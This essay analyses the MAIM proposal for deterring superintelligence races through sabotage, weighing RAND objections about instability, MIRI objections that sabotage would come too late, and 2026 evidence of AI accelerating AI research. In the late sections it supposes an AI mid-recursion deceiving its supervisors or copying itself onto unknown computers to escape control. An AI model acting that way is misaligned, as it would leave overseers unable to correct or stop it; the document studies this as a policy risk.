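Military AI can be dangerous long before superintelligence. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, blames AI for a recent confrontation between the two countries and complains that the technology industry is too busy with imaginary doomsdays to pay attention. Such a crisis is loss of control only if officers can no longer correct the system or turn it off, but a military that depended on its AI might be unable to do either in time.

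One reasonable answer is that a recursion is more urgent. Dependence grows over years, so voters, courts and legislatures have time to respond to it, whereas a recursion might be over before a legislature could act. This is a good reason to deal with the recursion first, but it is less reassuring about what happens afterwards, because the longer a society depends on a system, the harder it is to give the system up.

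### How the emphasis changes with the audience

The paper's abstract presents MAIM in terms of the balance of power. It discusses great-power conflict, rogue actors and bids for dominance, but doesn't mention losing control of AI. The executive summary, however, begins its account of deterrence with a state that loses control of its AI while rushing to gain superiority, which endangers every country. It then turns to a state that keeps control and threatens its peers. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter covers the same two possibilities in the opposite order.

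The *TIME* article mentions control only once. It asks American readers to imagine that China is about to reach superintelligence first, and says the United States would face an existential threat "regardless of whether Beijing could maintain control over what it was building". The rest of the article is about monopoly and advantage, and it describes MAIM as a framework designed partly "to maintain strategic advantage". It does not mention the authors' view that a full-throttle recursion would probably escape control.

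The Center's lobbying arm gave policymakers a similar version. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* opens with the fund's director, Varun Krovi, discussing how superintelligence could alter the balance of power. It lists the difficulty of controlling autonomous AI last among the paper's topics.

Hendrycks also announced the paper on LessWrong, an internet forum where many users have long feared that AI will kill everyone. His post, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (Hendrycks, 2025), reproduced the executive summary, so these readers read about loss of control first. But he did not recast the argument around their main concern. Arguing against an American Manhattan Project, he wrote that rivals would regard American superintelligence as a threat to their existence whether or not the Americans controlled it. The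 same claim appears in *TIME*.

In his interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks began with submarines and missile defence. When he explained why states would interfere with a recursion, the first reason he gave was loss of control. He said this would endanger many other states, "so they wouldn't like the sound of that", and added that a state that did control its AI would threaten them too. A few minutes later he summed up the reason for preventing a recursion as the risk of a sudden change in the balance of power.

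By September 2025 the order of the arguments had settled, with dominance first and loss of control second. Hendrycks and Khoja argue at length that a state with superintelligence could dominate its rivals, then write that a recursion is "also" a plausible way to lose control. They add that even the racing state's allies would have good reason to be alarmed, a point missing from the shorter versions. But when they argue that pursuing superintelligence can count as an act of war, they rely on dominance alone.

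The audience explains only part of this pattern. The texts for the general public and for policymakers have the least about control, but the executive summary, also meant for policymakers, puts it first. Length explains some of the rest, since an abstract has to leave things out. The authors state their opinion bluntly in a paper that anyone can download, so they were not hiding it. Still, an official who read only the short versions could easily conclude that the danger of a race is that China might win it.

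### An equal motive or a supporting one

The paper's central argument gives some support to the view that fear of a rival losing control of its AI is as much a motive for sabotage as fear of the rival keeping control. In the chapter on deterrence, Hendrycks and colleagues present these dangers as the two halves of their dilemma, in matching clauses, and do not rank them. Their opinion about full-throttle recursion even implies that loss of control is the more likely of the two. Their preferred red line, a recursion, also fits this view because both dangers become acute at that point.

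The September essay offers further support. Hendrycks and Khoja consider a state that is determined to build superintelligence no matter what. They propose tying the threat of sabotage to especially risky methods, such as recursion, so that the state will choose less risky ones. A safer method would not in itself do much to reassure a government that feared only domination, since its rival would then be more likely to succeed. The suggestion makes most sense if the aim is also to prevent an accident. The supervised recursion described at the end of the paper also supports this reading, since the paper calls for caution even from states that have already agreed to share the benefits.

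MIRI, whose researchers worry mainly about loss of control, says MAIM is meant to get countries to forestall dangerous AI development. It discusses the proposal alongside a 2023 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called for an international moratorium on advanced AI and said participating countries should be willing to destroy a rogue datacentre by air strike. Yudkowsky supported force as a last resort because he expected uncontrolled AI to be lethal, no matter who built it.

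Loss of control can be read as a supporting reason because Hendrycks and colleagues name other triggers for the response, a bid for dominance in the abstract and the pursuit of a strategic monopoly in the conclusion. After the matching clauses in the deterrence chapter, they describe a rival with far more powerful AI as a national security emergency. They predict that states will act rather than wait for the rival to turn a superintelligence into a weapon against them. That prediction concerns an AI that the rival controls, since a state cannot direct a weapon it has lost control of. The phrase "regardless of whether" in *TIME* and the word "also" in the September essay likewise make control a secondary concern.

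*Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that a sound strategy has to tackle deterrence, nonproliferation and strategic competition. It does not list keeping control of AI as a separate problem, and addresses it only indirectly, through the low tolerance for risk in the supervised recursion. Its practical measures, such as an escalation ladder and remote datacentres, help governments manage one another but do not make a government better at managing its own AI.

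The proposal treats an accidental loss of control over AI as at least as bad as a rival's victory, and probably more likely. But its prediction of what governments will do rests mostly on their fear of a rival's power. Defence ministries already think in those terms, whereas many officials in 2025 had never considered that an AI might escape its makers' control. An official who thinks that could never happen can still accept the prediction, and the authors seem to have written it with such an official in mind.

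## The objection that mutual sabotage would be unstable

A government that adopted MAIM would have to stay ready, perhaps for years, to attack a nuclear-armed rival over events inside the rival's computers. Three scholars at RAND, an American research organisation that helped develop nuclear strategy in the 1950s, think this would make conflict more likely. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) set out their objections in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* on 13 March 2025, about a week after the proposal appeared. Mazarr later restated them and proposed an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

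Mazarr calls MAIM compelling and agrees that a great power might start a preventive war if it feared subjugation by a rival's superintelligence. But he and his colleagues object to mutual sabotage as the remedy. They doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Even if the attacks worked, they would still worry about stability.

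### A hair trigger

Under MAIM, each government would have to judge when its rival was close enough to superintelligence to justify an attack. Rehman and colleagues think the signs would be too ambiguous, since no obvious threshold separates a dangerous project from an ordinary one. They expect each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and to misread some of what it saw. They write that the result "could be a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a passage Mazarr quotes in his later essay.

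Even a low error rate could be dangerous over several years. Suppose a government reviews its intelligence on a rival once a month, and each review has an independent 1 per cent chance of mistaking ordinary work for a bid for dominance. Over five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 per cent. If two governments watch each other this way, the chance that at least one of them raises a false alarm is about 70 per cent. They could demand stronger evidence before acting, but would then be more likely to miss a real bid.

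*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, discusses several of these problems. In his chapter, Karl Mueller, one of the three RAND critics, points out that a poor chance of success discourages an attacker only if attacking is expensive. Some attacks on AI would cost so little that a government might try one with hardly any hope of success.

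Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the instability critics describe comes from the race to superintelligence. In their view, poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs would push frightened governments into early attacks even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They think escalation is unavoidable if states act rationally and do not cooperate, and they propose red lines, an escalation ladder and inspections to make it less dangerous.

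One of RAND's own exercises gives some support to the idea that the danger comes from what people believe about the technology. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an artificial general intelligence (AGI). Those who thought the AGI would give its owner a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Miles Brundage also blames the race in his chapter of the RAND collection, and warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

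If governments would be tempted to attack anyway, this reply defeats the charge that MAIM would create the danger. Mazarr thinks that at present they are not. He says American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it can and then make better use of the technology. A government with that plan would have no reason to sabotage the research it hoped to copy. If this is how Beijing thinks, an American announcement of MAIM would add a threat of sabotage to a rivalry that did not yet have one.

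Opinion could change, and an Obama-era national security adviser has already called on the United States to prepare drills for strikes. The two sides disagree about whether to encourage the change. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to shift towards greater alarm about superintelligence, and think they should. Their scheme depends on that alarm, because officials who don't fear a rival's project won't threaten to sabotage it or expect anyone to sabotage theirs. Mueller advises a country leading the race not to oversell AGI's military potential if its rival feels insecure. He admits that the US government has little influence over this compared with companies that oversell AI to attract investment.

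The escalation ladder is a better but incomplete answer to the hair trigger. A false alarm that leads to a quiet intrusion and a spoiled training run is far less serious than one that leads to missiles. But the ladder doesn't reduce the number of mistakes, and might increase it. An official who would want overwhelming evidence before approving a missile strike might approve a deniable cyberattack on a hunch. For similar reasons, Mueller thinks limited attacks will be harder to deter than major wars, and he warns that a small war can grow into a big one.

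### What a threatened state has to lose

Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined government. The government would lose its project if it gave in and halted it or if its rivals sabotaged it, so it may as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage.

The objection is easier to assess as a sum. Let p be the chance that the project succeeds despite sabotage, G the value of superintelligence to the government, C the money it still has to spend, and H any further harm its rivals would inflict. Stopping is worth zero, and carrying on is worth

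p × G − C − H

If the rivals threaten only the project, H is zero, and a government with a 5 per cent chance of success will carry on whenever it values superintelligence at more than 20 times the remaining cost. A government that expected to become supreme would probably value it at far more than that. Mazarr adds that a state could prevent the attack by reaching superintelligence first, which would give it a reason to hurry.

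The claim that a state loses as much by obeying the threat as by defying it is too strong, however. The revised proposal concerns destabilizing projects, so a state could obey and keep most of its AI. If a datacentre used a fifth of its chips for an intelligence recursion and the rest for paying customers, its owners could stop the recursion and go on serving the customers, whereas an attack on the building's power supply would end both. Wider damage from sabotage therefore gives the owners more reason to stop, provided the rival can tell that the recursion has stopped and then leaves the building alone.

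Hendrycks and Khoja instead answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to stop, since the threat could push it towards less risky methods and make it divert money from research to protection. They also predict that no state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences if it expected the full range of responses.

The first part of this answer lowers the aim from preventing a bid for dominance to slowing it and making it somewhat safer, which would still be worthwhile. The prediction depends on the severe end of the escalation ladder, where H is large because rivals are threatening things other than the AI project. Rehman and colleagues would presumably agree that such threats can change a government's mind, but these are also the threats most likely to start a war. The reply therefore still leaves a choice between a mild threat, which may not deter a determined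 racer, and a severe one, which carries more of the risk that critics describe.

A state behind in the race might welcome an exchange of attacks. Mueller, citing the commentary he wrote with Rehman and Mazarr, compares this to a chess player gladly giving up a rook for the opponent's queen. If China destroyed the leading American project and the United States destroyed a weaker Chinese one in return, China would narrow the gap. The United States could not deter such an attack by threatening Chinese AI alone. It would have to threaten something China valued more, and China might doubt that the United States would carry out that threat over a damaged datacentre.

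This gives some support to the forecast behind MAIM, since it suggests that a losing state would have a motive for sabotage. It also suggests that the arrangement would be lopsided, because the leading state would have the most to lose from mutual sabotage and the most reason to move the dispute to another field where it was stronger.

### Readiness to strike first

Mazarr argues that MAIM "inverts" the logic that kept the nuclear peace, when neither superpower could attack safely because the other's nuclear forces could survive and retaliate. He grants that both sides tried at times to escape this position with weapons suited to a first strike and plans for fighting a nuclear war, but he thinks their political leaders always recognised that large nuclear strikes were futile. Under MAIM, states would keep the peace by staying ready to strike first.

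The difference matters most when a warning is unclear, because secure retaliation gives leaders time to think and a policy of preemption takes some of that time away. A president who receives a doubtful report of incoming missiles can wait for confirmation, knowing that submarines at sea will be able to retaliate if the report is true. Waiting to confirm a doubtful report of a recursion is riskier, because if the report is true, the rival gets stronger each week and may soon be strong enough to make sabotage impossible.

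Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics are judging MAIM by the standards of retaliation, when it is a form of preemption. They also point out that nuclear deterrence has lasted even though its textbook assumptions, such as rational leaders and secure retaliatory forces, have held only imperfectly in practice.

This refutes the argument that MAIM cannot work because it lacks the features of mutual assured destruction. A threat of sabotage might well discourage a project even if no submarines back up the threat. But Mazarr objects to the pressure to act early, and when Hendrycks and Khoja call the scheme preemption, they agree with him about where that pressure comes from. A state that preempts has to act before its rival finishes. The reply doesn't solve this problem, so Hendrycks and Khoja have to rely on inspections and continuing talks to give leaders more time.

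A mistaken act of sabotage would normally be much less destructive than a mistaken nuclear launch, which does help the case for MAIM. The victim might lose some months of work, and both countries would still have nuclear weapons to discourage anything worse. Mueller thinks those weapons may do much to prevent large attacks on AI infrastructure. He is also certain that, below some level, a state could make subtle or ambiguous attacks with little or no chance of a nuclear response, although neither side would know exactly where that level was. MAIM might therefore look less like a standoff than a long campaign of hacking and interference that occasionally threatened to escalate out of control.

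### Who the aggressor is

Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. In their view, a state that seeks total dominance through superintelligence is acting unilaterally, while its rivals are trying to preserve a balance of power. They admit that few people now regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many in 1930.

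The moral argument is persuasive when a state is on the verge of dominating everyone else, but it is much harder to apply to a company that says it is working on better office software and may or may not be close to a recursion. The law raises a similar difficulty because, as Mueller notes, a preemptive war may be legal but a preventive one usually is not. Hendrycks and Khoja can claim the stronger justification only for sabotage carried out late, when a state is surest of the danger and has the least time to deal with it.

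Whether MAIM is stable depends on how the target sees the attack. Engineers and officials who believe they are building useful technology will see sabotage as an attack on their country, however good the saboteur's reasons, and they may retaliate. So Hendrycks and Khoja have answered an accusation about who would be to blame for a conflict, but have not shown that the conflict would be less likely.

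Brundage offers a way to narrow the disagreement. He would let a coalition of states use security threats, in extreme cases, against a country that broke well-defined rules on AI safety and security. He admits that this may look little different from a preemptive strike, but says that preemptive strikes become likely partly because no such rules exist. A government that had helped write the rules would find it harder to call their enforcement unilateral. Hendrycks and Khoja want to reach a similar arrangement through talks about red lines. Their minimal version of MAIM, which needs no new treaty, would not have the same protection against being called unilateral.

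### Whether a rival's lead would justify an attack

All these replies assume that a rival's superintelligence would be worth going to great lengths to stop. The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He argues that AI, including superintelligence, is unlikely to free any state from the fear of nuclear retaliation.

To escape retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed practically all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombers at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse. If the attack had 1,000 essential steps and each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, it would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. Better AI might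 make each step more reliable, but Fearon does not see how AI could calculate the odds with any confidence without a real test.

The defender would also adapt. It could build decoys or choose its moves by coin tosses, which no intelligence can predict without the necessary information. It could move missile submarines to a lake such as Superior or Baikal, out of reach of anti-submarine forces. If a rival had a perfect missile shield, the defender could smuggle small nuclear devices into the rival's territory. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances under any missile shield.

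Fearon also sets a lower standard for a nuclear force than McNamara did. McNamara wanted enough surviving weapons to destroy a large part of Soviet society, but Fearon thinks a state is dangerous to invade if it can destroy some of the attacker's cities. North Korea's nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, even though it has a tiny economy and about 2 per cent of China's population. By this standard, imperfect tracking and an imperfect shield would help an attacker little, since even a few dozen surviving weapons would be too many.

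Fearon concludes that fear of a rival getting AGI first does not justify intensive arms racing or preemptive attacks. His argument goes further than that of Rehman and colleagues, who mainly argue that sabotage would be dangerous. If he is right, sabotage would also be unnecessary as a protection against conquest. A rival with superintelligence might grow very rich and win more on conventional battlefields, but it still could not safely conquer a nuclear power, or coerce one over something vital.

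This reassurance has gaps. Fearon accepts that AI could weaken retaliatory forces as states now deploy them, and that restoring them would bring costs and dangers of its own. He also has to limit what superintelligence could do. For example, he excludes mind control, since a state that could brainwash a rival's leaders would not need to defeat its missiles. He says that if people may imagine any power that physics allows, the only rational course would be to destroy all work on AI everywhere. Hendrycks thinks governments cannot safely bet that little military technology remains to be discovered, and he would say that Fearon is making that bet.

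Leaders might also attack because they believed that a rival was about to escape retaliation, even if it was not. Mueller thinks such beliefs matter more for stability than the truth about the technology. But this risk is a reason to explain Fearon's reasoning to governments and make nuclear forces harder to destroy, at least as much as it is a reason to prepare sabotage.

Fearon says he has no "considered views" on artificial entities that threaten security through their own agency. His argument could not easily cover them, because nuclear retaliation deters governments by threatening their cities and people, and an uncontrolled AI might have neither. He therefore gives a serious answer to the fear that a rival will control superintelligence, but does not address the fear that it will escape human control altogether.

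### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, depends on how superintelligence arrives. He expects it to come in many small steps over a longer time than some advocates suggest, with no single moment at which one state could impose its will on the others. He expects progress to be uneven, because fields such as biology and strategic decision-making are too complex and too subject to chance for extra intelligence to produce proportionate gains. Discoveries would still need testing and products would still need manufacturing, so many advantages would take years to appear. He also thinks developers will need new training methods, which will lead states to follow more varied paths.

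If he is right, a state has more to fear from a series of separate AI disasters than from sudden conquest, and few of them would come from another great power. Sabotaging a rival's datacentres would do nothing about a terrorist with a home-made pathogen. Mazarr therefore wants the United States to prepare for such shocks and to make preventive war less tempting. His strategy has four parts:

- **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They might also cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
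- **Intelligence.** The United States would learn as much as possible about AI in China and elsewhere. It would also look for early signs of misuse or loss of control, and learn to identify who was behind an attack.
- **Continued investment.** It would keep developing and applying AI so that it never fell decisively behind.
- **Resilience.** It would protect its AI industry by hiding, dispersing and defending facilities, and prepare the rest of society to withstand attacks and accidents. Mazarr considers this the most important part.

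Mazarr admits that Washington and Beijing trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. The investment is also a problem, because when two countries each spend whatever it takes to avoid falling behind, both speed up, and an outsider could hardly tell this from a race. Beijing might panic over an American budget that was meant to prevent panic in Washington.

Mazarr advises protecting datacentres, while *Superintelligence Strategy* advises against it. Both sides appeal to the Cold War, when strategists welcomed protection for missiles but feared it for cities. Mazarr treats datacentres like missile silos, which nobody will be tempted to attack if a first strike can't destroy them. Hendrycks and Khoja treat protected datacentres more like a missile shield, since a state with a protected project could escape the restraint that vulnerability imposes.

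Each comparison fits some datacentres. Protecting the systems that keep hospitals running or help defend computer networks threatens nobody, but protecting a secret recursion would alarm every other state. The same building could do all of these things, so a rival might not know which comparison applies. Mueller acknowledges in his chapter that a state cannot maximise both its protection and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals. He also doubts that the US government could easily make its AI industry vulnerable on purpose, because the industry is large, has many duplicate facilities and belongs mostly to private companies.

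The premise of gradual progress is also questionable, because a laboratory in the middle of a recursion might take hundreds of small steps in a month. Mazarr's point about factories and testing is stronger, since fast research in a datacentre will not build a fleet of drones overnight. It applies less to cyberattacks, or to an AI that escapes its operators, because neither depends on building factories. Mazarr accepts that a single profound threshold could change the situation. He relies on leaders seeing that progress is uneven and gradual, and staying calm because of it.

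### AGI Rideout

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) rely less on a particular forecast. They want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep as many options open as possible for afterwards. They say their strategy is neither a plan to win the race to AGI nor a way to slow it down.

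Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. A state that can "ride out" a nuclear attack does not have to fire first. They propose making American AI resilient enough that an attack would achieve little, and developing ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. A government that trusts its ability to counter such weapons has one less reason to sabotage the laboratories that might produce them.

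According to the *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), published on an anonymous blog, Frelinger and Mueller reject MAIM's attacks on AI infrastructure because they could cause catastrophic escalation, and propose two new bodies, a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI. The report's author doubts that new bureaucracies would speed up the American response, and thinks Beijing might see the hardening of American AI as preparation to pull away from rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja have the same worry about fortified projects.

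The blogger's main objection is that riding out the transition may be impossible if AI starts to improve itself. A nuclear arsenal does not improve itself while an enemy prepares to counter it, but a state with self-improving AI might produce new weapons faster than its rival could counter the old ones. The rival would then survive each surprise but fall further behind, so riding out the transition would only delay its defeat. Fearon's argument partly answers this objection, because a state with secure nuclear forces could still deter an invasion even if it lost every other contest. But that might not be enough for a state that cared about more than invasion.

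### If control were lost suddenly

Resilient Equilibrium and AGI Rideout are mainly strategies for relations between states. In their summary, Frelinger and Mueller discuss conflict, aggression and a rival's military power, but do not mention AI escaping human control. They also refuse to restrict the pace of progress, so a reckless American recursion could continue. In his 2025 chapter, Mueller sets aside the possibility of AI seizing military forces and starting wars, calling it unlikely and avoidable, at least in the near term.

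Mazarr pays the subject more attention. He expects the coming shocks to include loss-of-control events, in which AI models spontaneously cause harm, and he thinks some could be profoundly dangerous. He wants the government to watch for them, and his resilience programme includes work on keeping AI under control. But he places these events in a series of "serious but discrete perils". That description fits an AI that damages a power company's network before engineers shut it down, but not the case Hendrycks and colleagues fear most, an AI that humans can no longer stop.

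Resilience helps with the milder kind. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, whose participants stressed that the government would have to build its capabilities before the crisis began. They gave priority to fast analysis of AI and cyber incidents, sturdier critical infrastructure and a detailed response plan. These are preparations that experienced people would want, but an exercise cannot show that they would be enough.

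Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes a broader case for such preparations. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex technological systems are bound to fail sometimes. A country that recovers well might gain more from AI in the long run than one that develops it first. That prospect could also calm a country that is behind, since building resilience would be a better option than attacking the leader. In its summary of the paper, RAND adds that resilience becomes more important as AI accidents grow more severe and spread more easily between systems.

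Resilience becomes more important, but it is still not enough. People can recover from a disaster only if the damage stops or at least slows down. A country that takes a week to restore its power grid can withstand one attack a month but not one a day, particularly if the attacker studies each repair and finds a way around it. Backup generators, trained staff and paper records might keep hospitals open while engineers hunted for a rogue AI, and could decide the outcome if the AI were only moderately capable. But these measures would not give the engineers a way to defeat an AI that was improving faster than they were.

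Gradual progress would make this less likely, because early accidents would teach people how to handle later ones. If control were lost suddenly, the first serious accident might be decisive, and a government could help only by preventing it. Mazarr leaves room for research on control and for cooperation with China, either of which might prevent such an accident. But if a government had kept his pledge not to preempt and saw a rival start a recursion that it expected to go wrong, it would have to persuade the rival to stop or hope that it was wrong about the danger.

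## The objection that sabotage would start too late

People who worry most about loss of control tend to make the opposite complaint from the RAND scholars, that a government following the proposal would wait too long. The proposal's red line is an intelligence recursion, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect a full-throttle recursion to escape human control. A rival that waited for one to begin might attack only after the project's owners had lost control of it.

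David Abecassis of MIRI, writing for himself in April 2025, makes this case in most detail. He credits the proposal with seeing that states will not sit and watch a rival build superintelligence. He then draws on general deterrence theory, including earlier work by Mazarr, for seven conditions that successful deterrence has to meet:

1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
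2. The state making the threat can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. Its ability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. Its will to carry out the threat is credible.
6. The threatened harm outweighs whatever the other state would gain on balance.
7. The other state pays enough attention to costs and benefits.

Abecassis illustrates the framework with American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Washington is deliberately vague about how it would respond, but the red line is a large-scale attack, which is easy to recognise. China could hardly conquer the island without launching one, and satellites would detect the fleet. He thinks MAIM's main weakness is that it has no comparably clear line that rivals could monitor, though he also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project.

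### A short distance to runaway research

Hendrycks wrote on X that a recursion would probably take months, and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. Abecassis answers that a state that waits for a recursion reacts as late as it possibly can. The proposal allows companies to use AI that writes software by itself, which is ordinary business. If they used the same AI to develop its successors, it might soon produce something like a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. He calls the gap between the permitted use and such a weapon the "breakout" distance, a term from nuclear nonproliferation for how close a country with a civilian programme is to a bomb.

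Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who also work at MIRI, put the problem in terms of time. As Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, explain, countries must be able to detect and respond to dangerous AI development faster than any one of them can secretly get past the permitted level. In other words:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < breakout time

Suppose an intelligence agency needs eight weeks to detect a recursion and confirm the evidence. Its government then spends two weeks debating its response, and the attack takes another two. If the recursion needs a year to reach superintelligence, the government has nine months to spare, but if it needs only two months, it will get there at about the time the agency confirms the evidence.

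Hendrycks and Khoja think Abecassis is imagining a recursion that lasts days or weeks. They reply that most projections have it lasting months or years, which would leave rivals plenty of time to act.

That answer works well for a government that fears domination, because a rival cannot dominate anyone until it has built a powerful enough AI, and sabotage shortly before then would still help. But loss of control might come sooner. An AI halfway through a recursion could deceive its supervisors, or copy itself to computers they did not know about, before it was vastly better than humans at nearly everything. A government worried about this has less time than the projections suggest, though nobody knows how much less.

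Even after a successful attack, the targeted state would probably still have copies of an AI able to do research. Barnett and Scher warn that with such an AI the breakout time might be very short, even on limited hardware. They suggest that countries might have to delete these systems and go back to weaker ones, but add that this looks difficult to verify.

### Progress in small steps

Strategists use the term "salami slicing" for an advance in steps so small that none of them seems worth fighting over. Abecassis mentions Ukraine and Taiwan as familiar cases. He thinks AI research could advance towards a recursion in the same way, since AI's help to researchers grows smoothly. Nobody would need to plan it. A laboratory might let AI fix bugs in the spring, run experiments in the summer and choose the experiments in the autumn. People might approve each decision individually at first and later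 approve them in batches without reading them.

The wording of the red line makes this worse. A recursion has to be "fully autonomous", so research that AI only assists does not count. If AI did 95 per cent of a laboratory's work almost instantly and people did the remaining 5 per cent at their usual speed, research there would go 20 times as fast as before but still count as assisted. Under a literal reading of the definition, a state could get most of what its rivals fear without crossing the line, so the proposal would fail the first of Abecassis's conditions.

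Hendrycks and Khoja would not take it literally. Besides the power grid, they use law to show that a vague line can still work. Legislators often leave terms such as "reasonable" undefined, and people still obey the law. Hendrycks and Khoja consider tax law, which mostly avoids such terms, particularly fragile.

Vagueness helps against salami slicing. A laboratory that kept one employee to press an approval button could not assume it was safe, because its rivals had never promised to respect the letter of the definition. But people have a fair idea of what "reasonable" means in law because courts have ruled on it in thousands of cases, and the losing side has to accept the ruling. No court could settle for the United States and China whether an American company had automated too much. Each government would judge for itself, and the company would have to guess what foreign officials thought.

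Early acts of sabotage could serve some of the functions of a court. Hendrycks and Khoja would use them as a signal if talks failed. Sabotage may be a better answer to small steps than vagueness is, because it can also escalate in small steps. A rival could spoil one training run, then disable a cooling system if the work continued, so no single advance would have to justify a missile strike.

But this takes time, because the leaders of the target state have to learn of the damage, recognize it as a response to their research rather than bad luck, and order the laboratory to stop. They might receive several warnings if a recursion takes two years, but if it takes two months, even the first might arrive too late to matter. Like the earlier reply, this one therefore depends on the forecast that a recursion would be slow.

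### Abilities that appear after training

A state could draw the line earlier, at building an AI capable of autonomous research, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Abecassis objects that AI tends to improve in many areas at once, so a company that trains an AI to program better will probably also make it better at AI research. A ban on AIs that can do research would then block much of the commercial work that the proposal is meant to protect. Abecassis also argues that developers are bad at predicting what a new model will be able to do. For example, they could not say beforehand how good their next model would be at finding flaws in software.

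A model's abilities can also grow considerably after its main training is over. Developers can train it further on particular tasks or give it scaffolding, which is software that lets it use tools, keep notes and divide a job among copies of itself. A model could therefore cross the line of what is permitted within a few months, without anyone starting a new project for a spy to notice. Barnett and Scher point out that a large training run on thousands of chips is relatively easy to disrupt, but a little extra training of an existing model could be very hard to detect or prevent.

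Inspections might help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of a maiming attack would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish others for crossing a line if it cannot see where the line is, and it could see that only after using the threat to get inspections. He thinks a state could avoid this problem by threatening things not clearly connected with dangerous AI, but other states would have reason to resist such blackmail.

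Hendrycks and Khoja have a simpler answer to the charge of circularity, although they offer it in response to a different objection. As part of their jobs, intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and military hackers already prepare attacks on it. A state could begin with whatever its spies found and ask for inspections later. This answer is fair, but it assumes that someone who obtained the right documents would understand them, and events in 2026 cast doubt on that.

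### The line in late 2026

In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October on the model of that name, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research and development. AI had taken over some components of the work, but humans remained involved.

At the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, as quoted in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) traces the remark to the *Financial Times*. Both articles explain the term loosely, as AI that helps people build its successors.

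With that meaning, Google had not announced a recursion as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. But a foreign analyst would still have had trouble reconciling the chief's claim of a major factor in November with the safety report's finding of no significant acceleration in October. The pace might have changed in a few weeks, or the chief might have been speaking more loosely than the report was written.

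Readers in Beijing could have followed this debate in Chinese. In August the financial news site Wallstreetcn reported on a conference in Berkeley (鲍, *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*). Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, said there that AI was still far from redesigning itself independently. He described companies' use of models to help design parts of other models as a precursor, and compared it to using one steam engine to help build the next. Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected AI to redesign itself independently in 2027 or 2028.

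The best evidence from inside a laboratory comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff examined internal data on models, computing power and employees, and interviewed about 15 people. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. But the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

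A doubling may sound modest, but it implies a much larger change in how researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much larger. (Ajeya Cotra is at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) AI improves through greater computing power and through better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, and Cotra assumes that they matter about equally:

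speed of discovery ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, the pace at which researchers discover new methods rises with the square root of their labour, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. The easy discoveries also run out sooner, so this multiple has to keep rising. Cotra guesses that it is now about ten. She calls this very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12. If she is right, the research is still "AI-assisted", because people are still doing it, but they are getting through about ten days' work in a day.

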